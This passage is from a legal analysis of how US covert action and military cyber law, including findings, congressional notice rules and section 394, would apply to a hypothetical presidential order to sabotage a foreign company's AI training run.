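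This notice only partly makes up for the breadth of the finding. Radsan explained that the executive branch uses a memorandum of notification for these changes, which is technically a different document from the original finding. The statute requires the president to ensure that Congress is told of a significant undertaking, but it does not expressly require the president to make a new determination that attacking this particular target is necessary. Members of Congress might know which company the CIA had attacked without knowing whether the president had personally chosen it.

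### The 2018 finding on cyber operations

A broad finding has a reported precedent. *Secret Trump order gives CIA more powers to launch cyberattacks* (Dorfman, Zetter and colleagues, 2020), a Yahoo News investigation based on unnamed former officials, reported that President Trump had signed one in 2018. It focused on a method, covert action in cyberspace, whereas earlier findings had focused on an objective, such as preventing Iran from acquiring nuclear weapons. It named China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and might also have applied to other countries.

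The finding reportedly let the CIA approve many operations itself, without the NSC reviewing each one, so some went from idea to approval in weeks. One former official said the agency carried out at least a dozen operations over the next two years, some of them destructive.

The finding also made it easier to attack private organisations, including businesses, that the CIA believed were working for hostile intelligence services. A former official said the agency had once needed years of intercepted communications and dozens of pages of intelligence to show such a link, but that a vague resemblance was now enough. If that is accurate, it is directly relevant to the invented case, in which the target is a private company whose ties to its government may be uncertain.

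Chesney (2020), in *The CIA, Covert Action and Operations in Cyberspace*, was less alarmed. He thought the long delays under the old system suggested that some change was necessary, and noted that the investigation had alleged no illegality and identified no notable failures or abuses. He also doubted that the finding let the CIA destroy critical infrastructure at its own discretion, since it might only have allowed the agency to prepare for retaliation. Robert Eatinger, once the CIA's top lawyer, had no knowledge of the finding but thought that removing NSC oversight would be a significant departure. He believed civilians outside the intelligence agencies should make such decisions, as they do for the armed forces.

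The case for delegation is strongest when an opportunity will last only a few days and the harm would be small. It is weaker for an attack on a major AI project, because a mistake could start a confrontation between nuclear powers. Dorfman and colleagues also reported that officials had interpreted two older findings on Iran more and more broadly, until operations meant to stop its nuclear programme began to resemble an effort to destabilise its government. Officials could similarly broaden a finding against "dangerous" AI from one hazardous model to a country's whole AI industry.

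The public does not know whether the 2018 finding is still in force. If it is, and the company is Chinese, CIA lawyers might advise that version A needs no new finding, only notice of a significant undertaking. A cautious lawyer would reply that a finding about cyber methods in general does not show that the president judged this particular sabotage necessary.

### Whether the president may break international law

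Congress barred findings that violate the Constitution or a statute, but did not mention treaties or customary international law, the rules that states create by consistently following practices they believe the law requires. Krass, quoted in *Covert Action and International Law Compliance* (Deeks, 2013), interpreted this omission to mean that Congress had not prohibited the president from authorising covert action that would break customary law or a non-self-executing treaty, one that American courts cannot enforce until Congress passes a law to implement it. She considered the United Nations Charter such a treaty, and added that the United States generally respects international law in covert action "to the extent possible".

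Deeks thought the answer left important questions open, including whether the Constitution itself allows the president to break such rules. In 1989 the Justice Department had argued that presidents may breach customary international law because the United States must be able to help change it. Deeks doubted that this reasoning could apply to covert action, since a government can hardly change that law through acts it intends never to acknowledge.

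Others have disagreed about whether covert action may violate treaties. Combe (2016) concluded that the statute gives domestic legal authority to violate non-self-executing treaties and customary international law that Congress has not implemented, but forbids the CIA to violate self-executing treaties. Deborah Pearlstein, the law professor who wrote the Opinio Juris article, argued that all treaties bind the president, whether or not a court can enforce them, because the Constitution makes them the supreme law of the land.

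Pearlstein's distinction between a binding rule and an enforceable one is persuasive, but it might not stop the president from signing the finding. Executive branch lawyers review the draft, and if they accept Krass's interpretation, they will treat an unimplemented treaty as something for the president to weigh. The country's obligations to other states remain the same, so an operation that is lawful under U.S. law can still violate international law.

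### Whether sabotage of an AI project would break it

*“Attacking” Big Data* (Corn and Jensen, 2023) examines whether the United States could impede China's AI development by cyber sabotage, chiefly by corrupting training data or denying access to it. The two law professors said they were not advocating this. Their summary in Articles of War's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume* begins with the UN Charter's ban on the use of force. A state may use force only with the other state's consent, with the Security Council's authorisation, or in self-defence against an actual or imminent armed attack.

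Corn and Jensen thought that corrupting data was unlikely to amount to a use of force, and that most disruptive cyber operations would also fall below that threshold. They did not rule out exceptions, and noted that many people consider Stuxnet a use of force, although no state has said so. Of the attacks in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), quietly degrading a training run so that the finished model performs badly would probably stay below the threshold. Attacks on a data centre's cooling systems or a nearby power plant could cause physical damage, and it would be much harder to argue that they were not a use of force.

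If the operation did count as force, self-defence would probably not justify it. Corn and Jensen found China's AI development extremely unlikely to qualify as an imminent armed attack. In the invented case, analysts predict that a company will soon have a dangerous capability, not that a state is about to use it.

Article XII of the draft treaty against artificial superintelligence from *If Anyone Builds It* takes a broader view, declaring that superintelligence anywhere would threaten every party and that self-defence may require pre-emptive action. The parties could consent to protective action on their own territory. It would be much harder to use the treaty against a country that had refused to join, because states cannot remove another state's rights by agreeing among themselves.

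International law also forbids coercive intervention in matters that each state is entitled to decide for itself. Corn and Jensen considered an operation's purpose more important than the corruption of data. If the United States meant to dictate China's actions or deprive it of a protected choice, the sabotage might be coercive. The finding could matter because it must identify a foreign policy objective, and forcing Beijing to abandon advanced AI would look more coercive than delaying a single hazardous model.

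They said that much of this depends on the facts of each case, including where the data came from and how valuable it was to AI development. They also found few examples, if any, of how states treat coercive cyber operations. Their conclusion that carefully designed sabotage could be lawful is therefore easier to apply to limited data corruption than to destroying a company's most important project.

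Lawyers also disagree about whether a cyber operation can unlawfully violate another state's sovereignty if it is neither force nor intervention. Corn and Robert Taylor, a former senior Defense Department lawyer, denied that sovereignty is a separate rule that such an operation could break. Schmitt and Vihul (2017) answered in *Sovereignty in Cyberspace* that it is such a rule. They had worked on the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, in which a group of experts set out how international law applies to cyber operations. The group agreed that permanently disabling a server park from abroad would violate sovereignty, because the owner loses its use just as if someone had physically destroyed it, but did not agree about less severe effects. Corn and Taylor (2017) replied that Schmitt and Vihul had not identified the state practice needed to establish the rule.

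Masahiro Kurosaki, a Japanese professor of international law, would restrict sabotage much further. In *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (2026), he argued that customary law appears to be moving towards treating any unauthorised access to another state's networks as a violation, whether or not it does damage. France takes this position, as does the African Union on behalf of 55 states. On this view, version A would become unlawful as soon as the CIA entered the company's network. Kurosaki thought the rule especially suited to AI, because the damage from corrupted training data may stay hidden for months and stealing model weights leaves the original system working normally.

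Kurosaki may be right about the direction of change, but the rule is not yet settled. Britain does not accept that sovereignty has become a separate rule in cyberspace, the United States has avoided taking a position, and many Western states require some harmful effect for a violation. Widespread spying does not settle the matter. As Kurosaki pointed out, a state that breaks a rule while denying the act is not claiming a right to break it.

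Even if Corn and Jensen are right, existing law may not cover some of the harm. Samuel White of the National University of Singapore noted in Articles of War's *Year Ahead 2026* (2026) that the rules protecting civilians in war generally do not apply to sabotage before a conflict begins, although military and civilian systems often share data. Corrupted data could therefore reach hospitals or aid agencies that the planners did not mean to affect.

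The president also has a selfish reason to care about the sovereignty dispute. American officials now treat model weights as national security assets, but Kurosaki argued that their reluctance to recognise a firm rule of sovereignty leaves those assets without clear legal protection. If the president approves version A on the view that secretly entering a foreign company's training systems breaks no international rule, the United States will find it difficult to call the same act unlawful when another state does it to an American laboratory.

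## Informing Congress: full committees, the Gang of Eight and delayed notice

After signing the finding for version A, the president normally has to report it to Congress before the CIA disrupts the training run. Section 3093(c) of Title 50 provides three ways to report. Full notice goes to both intelligence committees and limited notice goes to the Gang of Eight, both before the operation starts. Delayed notice goes to the committees only after the operation has begun.

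### Who hears, and when

The table sets out the rules in the current U.S. Code.

| | Full notice | Limited notice | Delayed notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test for using it | None, because this is the normal rule | The president determines that limiting access is essential to meet extraordinary circumstances affecting vital US interests | None, but the president must explain the lack of prior notice |
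| Who receives the report | Both intelligence committees | The Gang of Eight, and any other congressional leaders the president adds | Both intelligence committees |
| When | As soon as possible after approval, and before the operation starts | Before the operation starts | After it starts, "in a timely fashion" |
| Form | A written report, with a signed copy of the finding for each committee's chair | A report of the finding, written reasons for limiting access, and a signed copy for each chair | A full account, a statement of reasons, and a signed copy for each chair |
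| What other committee members learn | The same as their leaders | That a finding has gone only to the leaders, and a general description of it | The same as their leaders, but late |

Limited notice allows the president to tell fewer people about an operation, but the president must still tell them before it begins. The provision on delayed notice applies when the president has given neither full nor limited notice, and it requires the president to state the reasons for "not giving prior notice". That wording makes sense only if full and limited notice both come beforehand. Erwin (2013) interpreted the law this way in *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications*, a Congressional Research Service study.

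DeVine's 2023 summary for the same service instead suggests that the president must inform the full committees "in a timely fashion" after every limited notice. That reading would make limited notice short-lived, but it does not fit the statute's wording, and it would leave little purpose for a rule, added in 2010, that requires the president to reconsider limited notice every 180 days.

As Erwin pointed out, a president who tells nobody in advance apparently cannot limit later notice to the Gang of Eight, because delayed notice goes to the full committees. A president who mainly wants few people to know therefore has a reason to brief the eight in advance. Lack of time to write a finding does not excuse not telling Congress either, because the emergency rule on written findings does not mention Congress.

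Beyond the president's report, agency heads must keep the intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of covert actions, including significant failures, and give either committee any material it requests. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Procedures Under Which Congress Is To Be Informed of U.S. Intelligence*, Congress meant this phrase to require complete and timely notice, in as much detail as the committees want. The duty is subject to "due regard" for protecting sources, methods and other exceptionally sensitive matters. In version A, the CIA might cite that qualification to withhold the name of an engineer who had let it into the company's network.

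The full committees might also learn of the policy behind an operation, because the U.S. Code's *Submission of covered documents and classified annexes* gives the president seven days to send them any new executive order, memorandum or policy directive. If the president issued a general directive on disabling dangerous foreign AI projects, committee members could read it while only their leaders knew that the CIA was carrying it out.

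### The 2010 amendments

Before 2010 the president had to give reasons for choosing limited notice, but the statute did not explicitly require them in writing or set a date for reconsidering the choice. The House Intelligence Committee's 2009 bill would have taken that choice away from the president and let each intelligence committee write its own procedures for restricting a briefing to some of its members.

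On 8 July 2009, the White House threatened to veto the bill. The Office of Management and Budget's *Statement of Administration Policy* (2009) called the existing rules part of a "fundamental compact" between Congress and the president. It also objected that the bill seemed to require the executive branch to disclose its internal legal advice.

The Senate's bill kept the Gang of Eight and tightened the reporting rules around it. Dennis Blair, the director of national intelligence, still indicated that he would recommend a veto, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications* (2010). The House passed its own bill in February 2010 by 235 votes to 168. In March, the White House budget director, Peter Orszag, objected that requiring presidents to report any change in a covert action, as the Senate proposed, would impose "unreasonable burdens", according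 to Government Executive's *OMB details many concerns with intelligence bills* (2010). The final law requires presidents to report only significant changes and undertakings.

That summer the Senate passed a softer bill that left out the general description for committee members, and won the administration's support. The House did not act on it. Speaker Nancy Pelosi then reached a compromise with the Senate and the White House that restored the description and added the 180-day review. Senator Kit Bond, the Senate committee's senior Republican, called the new wording on the description "somewhat weaker" than the Senate's original, in a speech printed in the Congressional Record's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2010* (2010).

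It was weaker because the president must describe the operation only in a way "consistent with the reasons for not yet fully informing all members". Feinstein (2010), the committee's chair, told the Senate in *Intelligence Authorization Act* that limited notice was supposed to protect certain sensitive aspects of an activity, not to hide whole programmes from the full committees. But she put into the record a letter from Robert Litt, the chief lawyer for the director of national intelligence. Litt understood the new wording to leave "sufficient flexibility to craft a description that the President deems appropriate", and said the president's advisers would recommend signing the bill on that understanding.

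Obama adopted Litt's interpretation in his *Statement on Signing the Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2010* (2010). In version A, the other committee members might therefore learn that the president had approved a covert action to protect American technology, but not that the CIA was about to sabotage a particular company's work. They could ask for more information, but would have little idea what to ask about.

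The administration also narrowed the committees' new right to learn the legal basis for a covert action. Weich (2010), writing for the Justice Department, accepted that Congress could require an explanation of the legal basis but not the confidential advice behind it. Members could therefore learn that government lawyers did not consider the sabotage a use of force, but not how confident the lawyers were or which facts they had assumed.

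The amendments made it easier to establish later which members of Congress had been told. The president must now record which members receive a finding and when, along with the written reasons for limiting access. But the statute does not require the White House to give Congress a copy of this record.

Since then, Congress has shown more interest in AI than in these rules. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) describes eleven sections on AI, including security research, export licences and the use of AI to choose targets. None would change how a president reports the sabotage of a foreign AI project.

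### How long limited notice can last

Suppose the president approves version A on 1 March 2027 and chooses limited notice. Analysts expect the company to finish training on 26 March.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | The president signs the finding |
| 3 March 2027 | The Gang of Eight receive the finding and the written reasons for limiting access, and the other committee members receive a general description |
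| 4 March 2027 | The CIA begins to disrupt the training run |
| 26 March 2027 | The training run would have finished |
| 30 August 2027 | Deadline for opening the finding to all committee members or sending the eight new reasons for keeping it closed |
| 26 February 2028 | Next deadline, if the president sent new reasons on 30 August |
| 24 August 2028 | Next deadline, if the president renewed again on the last possible day |
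| 20 February 2029 | Next deadline after a third renewal, one month into the next presidential term |

The 180 days start when the president submits the reasons. Each new statement starts another 180 days, and the statute does not limit how many times a president may do this. The president must conclude each time that continued secrecy is essential, but does not need anyone else to agree. The process can continue after the operation ends, so most committee members might still be waiting for the finding two years after the training run failed.

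The first deadline would also come too late to affect the decision. By 30 August 2027 the company would have missed its date by five months, and any retaliation might already have begun. The review could still help Congress learn whether the forecast was right.

Under the statute, the president's renewed reasons for secrecy go only to the leaders entitled to limited notice. Feinstein described the rule this way in the Senate, although Erwin wrote that the reasons go to all members of the intelligence committees. The leaders who receive the reasons already know about the covert action, and the other members cannot test the reasons because they do not see them.

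Bond did not expect the reviews to trouble the executive, which he said often reconsidered such restrictions anyway. He thought the reviews were useful because an operation can become less sensitive with time. That could easily happen in version A if the company worked out what had gone wrong and publicly accused the United States. A president who then renewed limited notice would be keeping from the full committees something the company already knew, although the details of how the CIA got in might still need protection.

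If the company started another training run and the president approved new sabotage as a significant undertaking, the president could again report it to only the same eight leaders.

### What the eight can do

No member of Congress can veto the operation. Senator Howard Baker secured a provision in the 1980 law making clear that the executive does not need the committees' approval to begin an intelligence activity. A leader can, however, object on 3 March. The four leaders from the opposing party could tell the president that the forecast looked weak, or that they would criticise the operation if it became public. Some observers quoted by Erwin believed that an administration would have to think carefully before going ahead against such objections.

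Peter Hoekstra, then the senior Republican on the House Intelligence Committee, rejected colleagues' claims that they had been powerless. "This is nuts," he told a reporter in 2009, adding that he had once complained to President George W. Bush and got a policy changed. But Hoekstra belonged to Bush's party. A president may give less weight to an objection from the other party, and may disregard it entirely after deciding that a foreign AI model threatens the country.

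Congress has firmer control through funding, but this works slowly. The CIA usually pays for the start of a covert action from its contingency reserve, which Congress replenishes each year. The Gang of Eight could urge the committees not to replenish the reserve, but as Erwin noted, they would first have to tell the committees about the operation. In version A, the sabotage would also be over long before the next budget.

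A provision in the Senate's 2009 bill would have worked faster, by letting one intelligence committee hold up funding for certain intelligence activities for up to 90 days by asking for more information. Weich objected that this was unconstitutional, because Congress can control how the executive carries out a law only by passing another law. A 90-day delay would have outlasted the training run, so it would have amounted to a veto of this operation. The current statute gives the committees no such power over covert action.

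Just Security's *Will the Intelligence Committees Meet the Challenge of CIA Covert Action* describes several other tools the committees have. It was published after President Trump confirmed that he had authorised covert action in Venezuela. The Senate committee can use its control over nominations to senior CIA posts as leverage. Both committees are also supposed to alert the appropriations committees, or even a whole chamber, to important matters, under procedures that protect classified information. In the 1980s Edward Boland, who chaired the House Intelligence Committee, helped arrange a secret session of the House before a debate on American support for the Contra rebels in Nicaragua. Congress cut off funding for the rebels in 1984, and Reagan accepted the decision.

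That example is encouraging but has limited bearing on version A, because Boland acted after major newspapers had published details of the programme. If the sabotage stayed secret, a cautious chair would have no public argument to join. The House and Senate can also vote to publish classified information over a president's objection, but a leader who learned of an operation through a limited notice would first need to persuade committee colleagues who had seen only a general description.

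It is unclear how much members of the Gang of Eight could tell the full committees. In 1980 Senator Walter Huddleston, who managed the bill in the Senate, said that the eight would decide when to inform the full committees and that the committees would write procedures for doing so. Erwin found no such procedures in the committees' rules, and any that existed seemed to have come from the executive branch. The 2010 amendments require the president to reconsider the limits on access every 180 days, but they do not address whether the leaders may share what they know.

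In practice, leaders have had little help with these decisions. Representative Jane Harman, then the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, complained to Bush in 2006 that members briefed in this way could not take notes, consult their lawyers or talk to committee colleagues. She was writing about a surveillance programme, but the same restrictions would do even more harm in version A. A party leader probably could not judge the technical forecast alone, and could not freely ask an AI engineer, or perhaps even the committee's own technical staff, whether it made sense.

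The intelligence committees' staff directors are sometimes included in Gang of Four briefings, an informal practice in which the executive briefs only the chairs and senior opposition members of the two committees. The statute does not forbid staff at a Gang of Eight briefing, but it does not give the leaders a right to bring them.

### Whether so few people should know

Limited notice began as a way of telling Congress more. After President Carter did not tell Congress about the Iran hostage rescue mission in advance, Senator Birch Bayh, who chaired the Senate committee, suggested that future presidents worried about leaks could tell a smaller group "so that at least somebody in the oversight mechanism would know". If a president would otherwise have delayed notice, telling eight leaders leaves Congress better placed to object.

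The fear of leaks is reasonable in the invented case. If the company learned of the plan, it could disconnect the affected machines, move its work or finish early, and any agent inside it could be in danger. The 1991 conference report shows that Congress had such operations in mind. The negotiators reserved limited notice for covert actions of such extraordinary sensitivity or risk to life that "as few individuals as possible" should know about them.

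They also expected the president to restrict knowledge inside the executive branch to the same degree. The eight can therefore ask how many officials know. If planners at the CIA, the NSA, the White House and several departments have all discussed the attack, the president will struggle to explain why telling the remaining committee members is too risky. If only a handful of officials know, the claim is more believable, but fewer people will have checked the forecast.

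Speed is a weaker reason for limiting notice to the Gang of Eight. Full and limited notice must both come before the operation, and neither requires a vote. Assembling two committees might take a day longer than reaching eight leaders, which would matter only if the CIA had to act almost immediately. A president with three weeks to act has time to inform both committees.

Under limited notice, the few leaders who are told about an operation cannot act together with the members whose votes they would need. *Putting Intelligence Oversight on Stronger Footing*, a 2010 paper from the Washington think tank Third Way, argued that the practice had left the committees "powerless to act as a body". A committee can question witnesses, compare members' judgements and credibly threaten to cut funding, while a few leaders briefed separately in private can do much less.

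Wider notice would not guarantee a better result. The Just Security article lists several times when the full committees failed to investigate programmes or gave way when an administration refused them information. It also quotes the scholar Loch Johnson, who observed that "cheerleaders" for the intelligence agencies have outnumbered champions of accountability in Congress. Even so, if both committees were told, more people would read the forecast, including staff who could question it. The operation would be less secret, but the president could often limit this by withholding operational details. For version A, the name of the target and the evidence of danger matter more to oversight than the method of entry.

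### How late is "timely"?

A president who delayed notice would still have to report to the committees "in a timely fashion". Congress and the executive have disagreed about what those words mean since Congress enacted them in 1980.

The sponsors left room for the disagreement. Huddleston told the Senate that a president could withhold prior notice only by claiming constitutional authority, and could not make the same claim to avoid giving timely notice afterwards. Boland told the House that the president "must always give at least timely notice". But Senator Jacob Javits said that neither side was giving up its view of the Constitution, and that Congress was "leaving that dispute for another day".

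The dispute returned when the Reagan administration kept its arms sales to Iran from the committees for months. The Justice Department's *The President's Compliance with the "Timely Notification" Requirement of Section 501(b)* (1986) defended the delay. Assistant Attorney General Charles Cooper, who wrote the opinion, began by claiming that the Constitution gives the president all powers over foreign affairs that it does not assign elsewhere. He relied heavily on *United States v. Curtiss-Wright*, in which the Supreme Court in 1936 called the president the "sole organ" of the federal government in international relations. Cooper argued that lawyers should read any statute affecting this power as leaving the president as much discretion as its words allow, since a stricter reading would raise constitutional doubts.

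"Timely" is vague, and elsewhere the same law used the stricter phrase "fully and currently informed". A fixed deadline would also prevent presidents from keeping longer operations secret until they were finished. Cooper concluded that the president had "virtually unfettered discretion" over when to tell Congress and could wait until disclosure would no longer threaten the operation's success.

The opinion has weaknesses, some of which Cooper acknowledged. He wrote it under time pressure and did not try to cover every argument on both sides. Congress had authorised the arms embargo at issue in *Curtiss-Wright*, so other lawyers have treated the court's remarks about the president's independent power as not essential to the decision. Cooper disagreed. He also had to explain away testimony by Stansfield Turner, Carter's CIA director, that Congress should generally hear at the outset about activities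 with long-term consequences. Sabotage meant to change which country leads in AI would fit that description.

Cooper applied the same argument to funding. He admitted that the rule on the contingency reserve, read literally, might always require advance notice to Congress, but he thought the president could withhold that notice too, because otherwise the rule would defeat the power to delay. The current rule still refers to the reporting requirements for covert action, so lawyers could disagree about this again if the CIA needed the reserve for version A.

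Both intelligence committees rejected the opinion. A proposal in Congress would have required notice within 48 hours of the signing of every finding. A draft statement by the Reagan administration, now held by the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, opposed the proposal because it would remove flexibility. The draft also said that Reagan had given prior notice in virtually every case.

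In 1989 the Senate committee asked the new president, George H. W. Bush, to disown Cooper's conclusion. Bush replied in a letter from the White House (1989) to the committee's chairman, Senator David Boren, that he expected to give prior notice in almost all cases and otherwise to notify Congress "within a few days". If he waited longer, he would rely on his constitutional authority. He offered the committees a practice they could accept but did not concede that the law required it.

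The compromise nearly broke down the next year. Congressional negotiators wrote that presidents could withhold prior notice only in "exigent circumstances" and that "timely" meant within a few days, with no exceptions. Bush cited this interpretation as one reason for refusing to sign the 1990 bill, calling it an unconstitutional restriction on the president.

The negotiators were more careful in 1991. A June draft of their explanation, also at the National Security Archive (1991), noted which additions the White House had accepted. In their final report, they denied that re-enacting the old phrase meant accepting Cooper's opinion, and said that notice within a few days matched the meaning Congress intended. But they conceded that this interpretation could not bind the president if the Constitution allowed a longer delay, and that neither Congress nor the president could settle whether it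 did. The courts, which alone could settle that question, have not done so.

When Bush signed the bill in August 1991, he repeated his promise about timing. He also claimed constitutional authority to withhold information whose disclosure could significantly impair foreign relations, national security or the executive's internal deliberations. A president could use that claim to notify Congress on time and still leave out important facts.

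Congress's reading of the statute is the stronger one. Congress re-enacted the phrase after its negotiators had explained what it meant, and the president who signed the bill had promised to act within about the same period. Robert Gates, Bush's nominee to run the CIA, said he would consider resigning if a president kept Congress uninformed for more than a few days. A later president could still claim the constitutional power that Bush reserved.

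The disagreement could matter more for AI sabotage than it did for arms sales. If the CIA began on 4 March without telling anyone in Congress, the committees would expect to hear by about 8 March. Under Cooper's test, how long the president could wait would depend on how the sabotage worked. If the CIA shut down the data centre and the run failed that day, the president would soon have little operational reason to stay silent. If it quietly degraded the model so that the company kept spending money on a system that would never perform well, the operation would keep working for as long as the company did not know, and the president could keep saying that it was too early to tell Congress.

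## Sending the operation through the military instead

A president who wants the training run stopped can give the job to Cyber Command instead of the CIA. If the cyberattack is secret (version B), the president needs no finding as long as the attack counts as a traditional military activity. An acknowledged cyberattack (version C) or an open missile strike on the data centre (version D) is not covert action. In all three versions, Congress will probably hear about the attack only afterwards.

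### What counts as a traditional military activity

Congress exempted traditional military activities in 1991 without defining them, but its negotiators explained the term in a conference report passage that DeVine quotes. Military personnel must carry out the activity under the direction and control of a US military commander. The activity must precede and relate to hostilities involving American forces, whether under way or anticipated. The US role in the overall operation must also be apparent, or the government must intend to acknowledge it. One part of that operation can stay secret. For example, soldiers could disable a radar station before an invasion and the government could deny it forever, because the US role in the invasion itself would be apparent.

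Version B meets the requirement of military command, but the other two requirements are much harder to satisfy. The United States is not fighting the company's home country, so the hostilities would have to be anticipated. The conferees defined "anticipated" narrowly. They tied it to approval by the National Command Authorities (the president and the defense secretary) and to operational planning for hostilities, so an analyst's opinion that war is likely would not be enough.

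The word matters here because many advocates of AI sabotage see it as a way to avoid a war. If the president orders Cyber Command to ruin the training run and hopes that nothing else happens, the sabotage does not precede planned hostilities or belong to a larger operation that the United States will acknowledge. By the 1991 description alone, version B would be covert action even though the armed forces carried it out.

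A government lawyer could try to connect the sabotage to a war plan. Armed forces prepare for many conflicts that never happen, and a powerful AI model could affect most of them. Careful planners would also prepare for the rival to retaliate, so the sabotage could itself prompt the planning that makes it look like a military activity.

In 2009 the House intelligence committee objected to loose connections of this kind, complaining that the Defense Department labelled secret work "operational preparation of the environment" wherever it had "the slightest nexus" to a theoretical, distant operation. In 2016 the committee told the department to err on the side of including such work. Its complaint was about intelligence gathering, but the danger is greater with sabotage. If a possible future war were enough to count as "anticipated", almost any attack on a leading AI company would qualify, because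 any advanced model might have military uses.

In a 1990 report quoted by DeVine, the Senate Intelligence Committee said that some secret support for a military operation needs its own finding, including the recruitment of foreign nationals with access to the target country. By that standard, if American officers recruited an engineer inside the company to help Cyber Command, the recruitment would need a finding. The Defense Department, however, classes such work as preparation of the environment, which it considers a traditional military activity.

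### The 2018 law on secret cyber operations

In August 2018, Congress removed much of this difficulty for cyberattacks through section 1632 of the defense authorisation act for fiscal year 2019. The provision, now in section 394 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, treats a "clandestine" military operation in cyberspace as a traditional military activity for the purposes of the covert action statute. It defines such an operation as one that the government intends not to be "apparent or acknowledged publicly", almost the same words Congress used in 1991 to define covert action. The usual distinction between hiding an operation and hiding its sponsor therefore has little effect here.

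Section 394 also affirms that the military may operate in cyberspace "short of hostilities" and in places where no hostilities are occurring. A secret military operation qualifies for the exemption only if the president or the defense secretary authorises it and it fits at least one of three descriptions.

The broadest covers an operation that forms part of a military plan. The president or the secretary must have approved the plan "in anticipation of hostilities", but Congress added the alternative "or as directed" by either of them, without making clear what they must direct. Lawyers could read this in several ways:

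- On a strict reading, version B qualifies only if it belongs to a plan for an expected conflict, which brings back the problem with the 1991 test.
- On a looser reading, the operation must belong to an approved plan, but the president can direct that plan without expecting hostilities.
- On the loosest reading, an order from the president or the secretary is enough by itself.

The loosest reading is hard to defend because the definition already requires the president or the secretary to authorise every operation. If their order alone were enough, the rest of the list would have no purpose. The middle reading fits the words best. Version B could meet it easily because Cyber Command would write a plan for the attack anyway.

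The law also covers operations "to deter, safeguard, or defend against attacks or malicious cyber activities" aimed at the United States or at Defense Department systems and other assets. A training run is not an attack, and the finished model might be as useful to chemists as to hackers. Officials could argue that destroying one model would deter other companies from building dangerous ones, but the law refers to deterring attacks, not research. They would have a better argument if intelligence showed that the company was training the model for a group already breaking into American networks.

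A related law from 2022 does not help either. It lets the president order Cyber Command to act abroad when a foreign power is conducting an "active, systematic, and ongoing campaign of attacks in cyberspace" against the US government or critical infrastructure. A forecast that a private company will have a dangerous capability in a few weeks does not describe an ongoing campaign.

Finally, the exemption covers operations "in support of information related capabilities", a military term for the means of influencing or disrupting an opponent's decisions. Corrupting a model so that it misled foreign commanders might fit, but preventing a company from finishing a commercial model would fit only under a strained reading, even if the company's government hoped to use the model later.

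Version B therefore probably qualifies, but mainly because of an ambiguous phrase about plans. The most natural public argument, that the United States was defending itself against a dangerous AI, is weaker under the statute. Section 394 also extends to "associated preparatory actions", so the Defense Department could claim that it now covers recruiting the engineer. The section does not mention the Senate committee's view that such recruitment needs a finding.

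### Why Congress made the change

The negotiators on the 2018 act wrote that the military had been held back because officials could not agree whether secret cyber operations were traditional military activities or covert actions that needed findings. Outside areas of active hostilities, the Defense Department could therefore propose only attacks it was willing to conduct openly, from computers that others could trace to the United States. The negotiators saw "no logical, legal, or practical reason" to allow extensive secret military activity on land, at sea, in the air and in space but not in cyberspace. They also complained that the executive branch had "squandered years in interagency deliberations".

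They were right about the practical problem. A military that must identify itself before every cyberattack gives its opponents time to prepare, and computer networks do not stop at the edges of war zones. Their comparison with other kinds of warfare is less convincing. Under the 1991 description, a secret raid on land had to relate to hostilities, and the wider operation had to be one the government would acknowledge. Section 394 can exempt a secret cyberattack that meets neither condition, so it is more permissive towards cyberattacks than the 1991 description was towards raids on land.

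Congress wrote one exemption that covers both disabling a hacker's server and sabotaging a rival's most important AI project. Supporters could reply that most military cyber operations do far less damage than a raid and that commanders need to conduct them often. That is a good reason to let Cyber Command disable the server without a finding, but it does not apply well to the invented case, in which the president attacks the AI project because its success might change the balance of power.

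In *The Domestic Legal Framework*, Chesney took a favourable view of the law on military cyber operations as a whole, calling it the product of "recurring and constructive congressional engagement". The order of events gives this view some support. Congress created a duty to report sensitive cyber operations in 2017, a year before it passed the exemption, and strengthened or rewrote parts of that duty in 2019 and 2021. Congress kept some oversight, but it replaced a report that normally comes before the operation with reports that come afterwards and go to different committees.

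### Approval inside the executive

Section 394 makes the president or the defense secretary responsible for authorising version B. Unlike the covert action statute, it does not require them to do so in writing, to identify a foreign policy objective, or to prepare a plan in case the operation is exposed. Presidential policy partly makes up for this, but most of that policy is secret.

President Obama's 2012 directive on cyber operations, which Edward Snowden leaked, required the president's specific approval for operations likely to have significant consequences. President Trump replaced that directive in August 2018 with National Security Presidential Memorandum 13 (NSPM-13), *United States Cyber Operations Policy*. NSPM-13 is classified, but Paul Ney, then the Defense Department's general counsel, said in 2020 that it allows the president to delegate defined authorities to the defense secretary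 for urgent military cyber operations. Commanders no longer had to take every such proposal through a long White House review.

In the invented case, the president already wants the attack, so delegation would matter more for responsibility than for speed. The president could tell the defense secretary in general terms to deal with the threat, and the secretary could approve the operation under delegated authority. If it went badly, each could blame the other. A finding makes that harder because only the president can issue one.

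The Biden administration reviewed NSPM-13 in 2022 and reportedly kept most of the delegation. Nextgov/FCW's *Trump admin to revisit bedrock cyber policies as it implements new strategy* (2025) reported that the White House was planning to review NSPM-13 again, though its four unnamed sources cautioned that some of the plans might change. One person familiar with the administration's thinking said it intended to "take off the kid gloves" at agencies that already have legal authority to hack.

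The government has not published a successor, but one may exist. EPIC's *Presidential Directives on Cybersecurity* explains that presidents do not have to publish such directives in the Federal Register and that many are highly classified. The public therefore cannot tell whether the defense secretary could now approve version B alone, or which other departments would have a chance to object.

A narrower memorandum from August 2026 gives some idea of the process. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Expands Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) announced a partnership with vetted American companies against foreign criminal groups. The law firm Wiley, in *Navigating the New Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber Enabled Crime*, thought the memorandum's system of review and approval resembled NSPM-13's in many respects. The companies need the government's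 express written approval before they conduct operations that affect other people's systems, and they must obey American law and the country's international obligations. A lawful foreign AI company would not be a proper target under a programme against organised crime.

Congress may soon give contractors a part in military operations too. The Senate Armed Services Committee included a pilot program in its defense bill for fiscal year 2027, which Congress had not finished in early December 2026. Contractors would use their own equipment to gain and keep access to foreign networks. The commander of Cyber Command would have authority over their work, and cleared military or civilian staff would supervise it directly. Part of the 1991 description is that military personnel carry out the operation, which would be harder to say if Cyber Command used a contractor to get into the AI company's network.

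### What the defense committees learn

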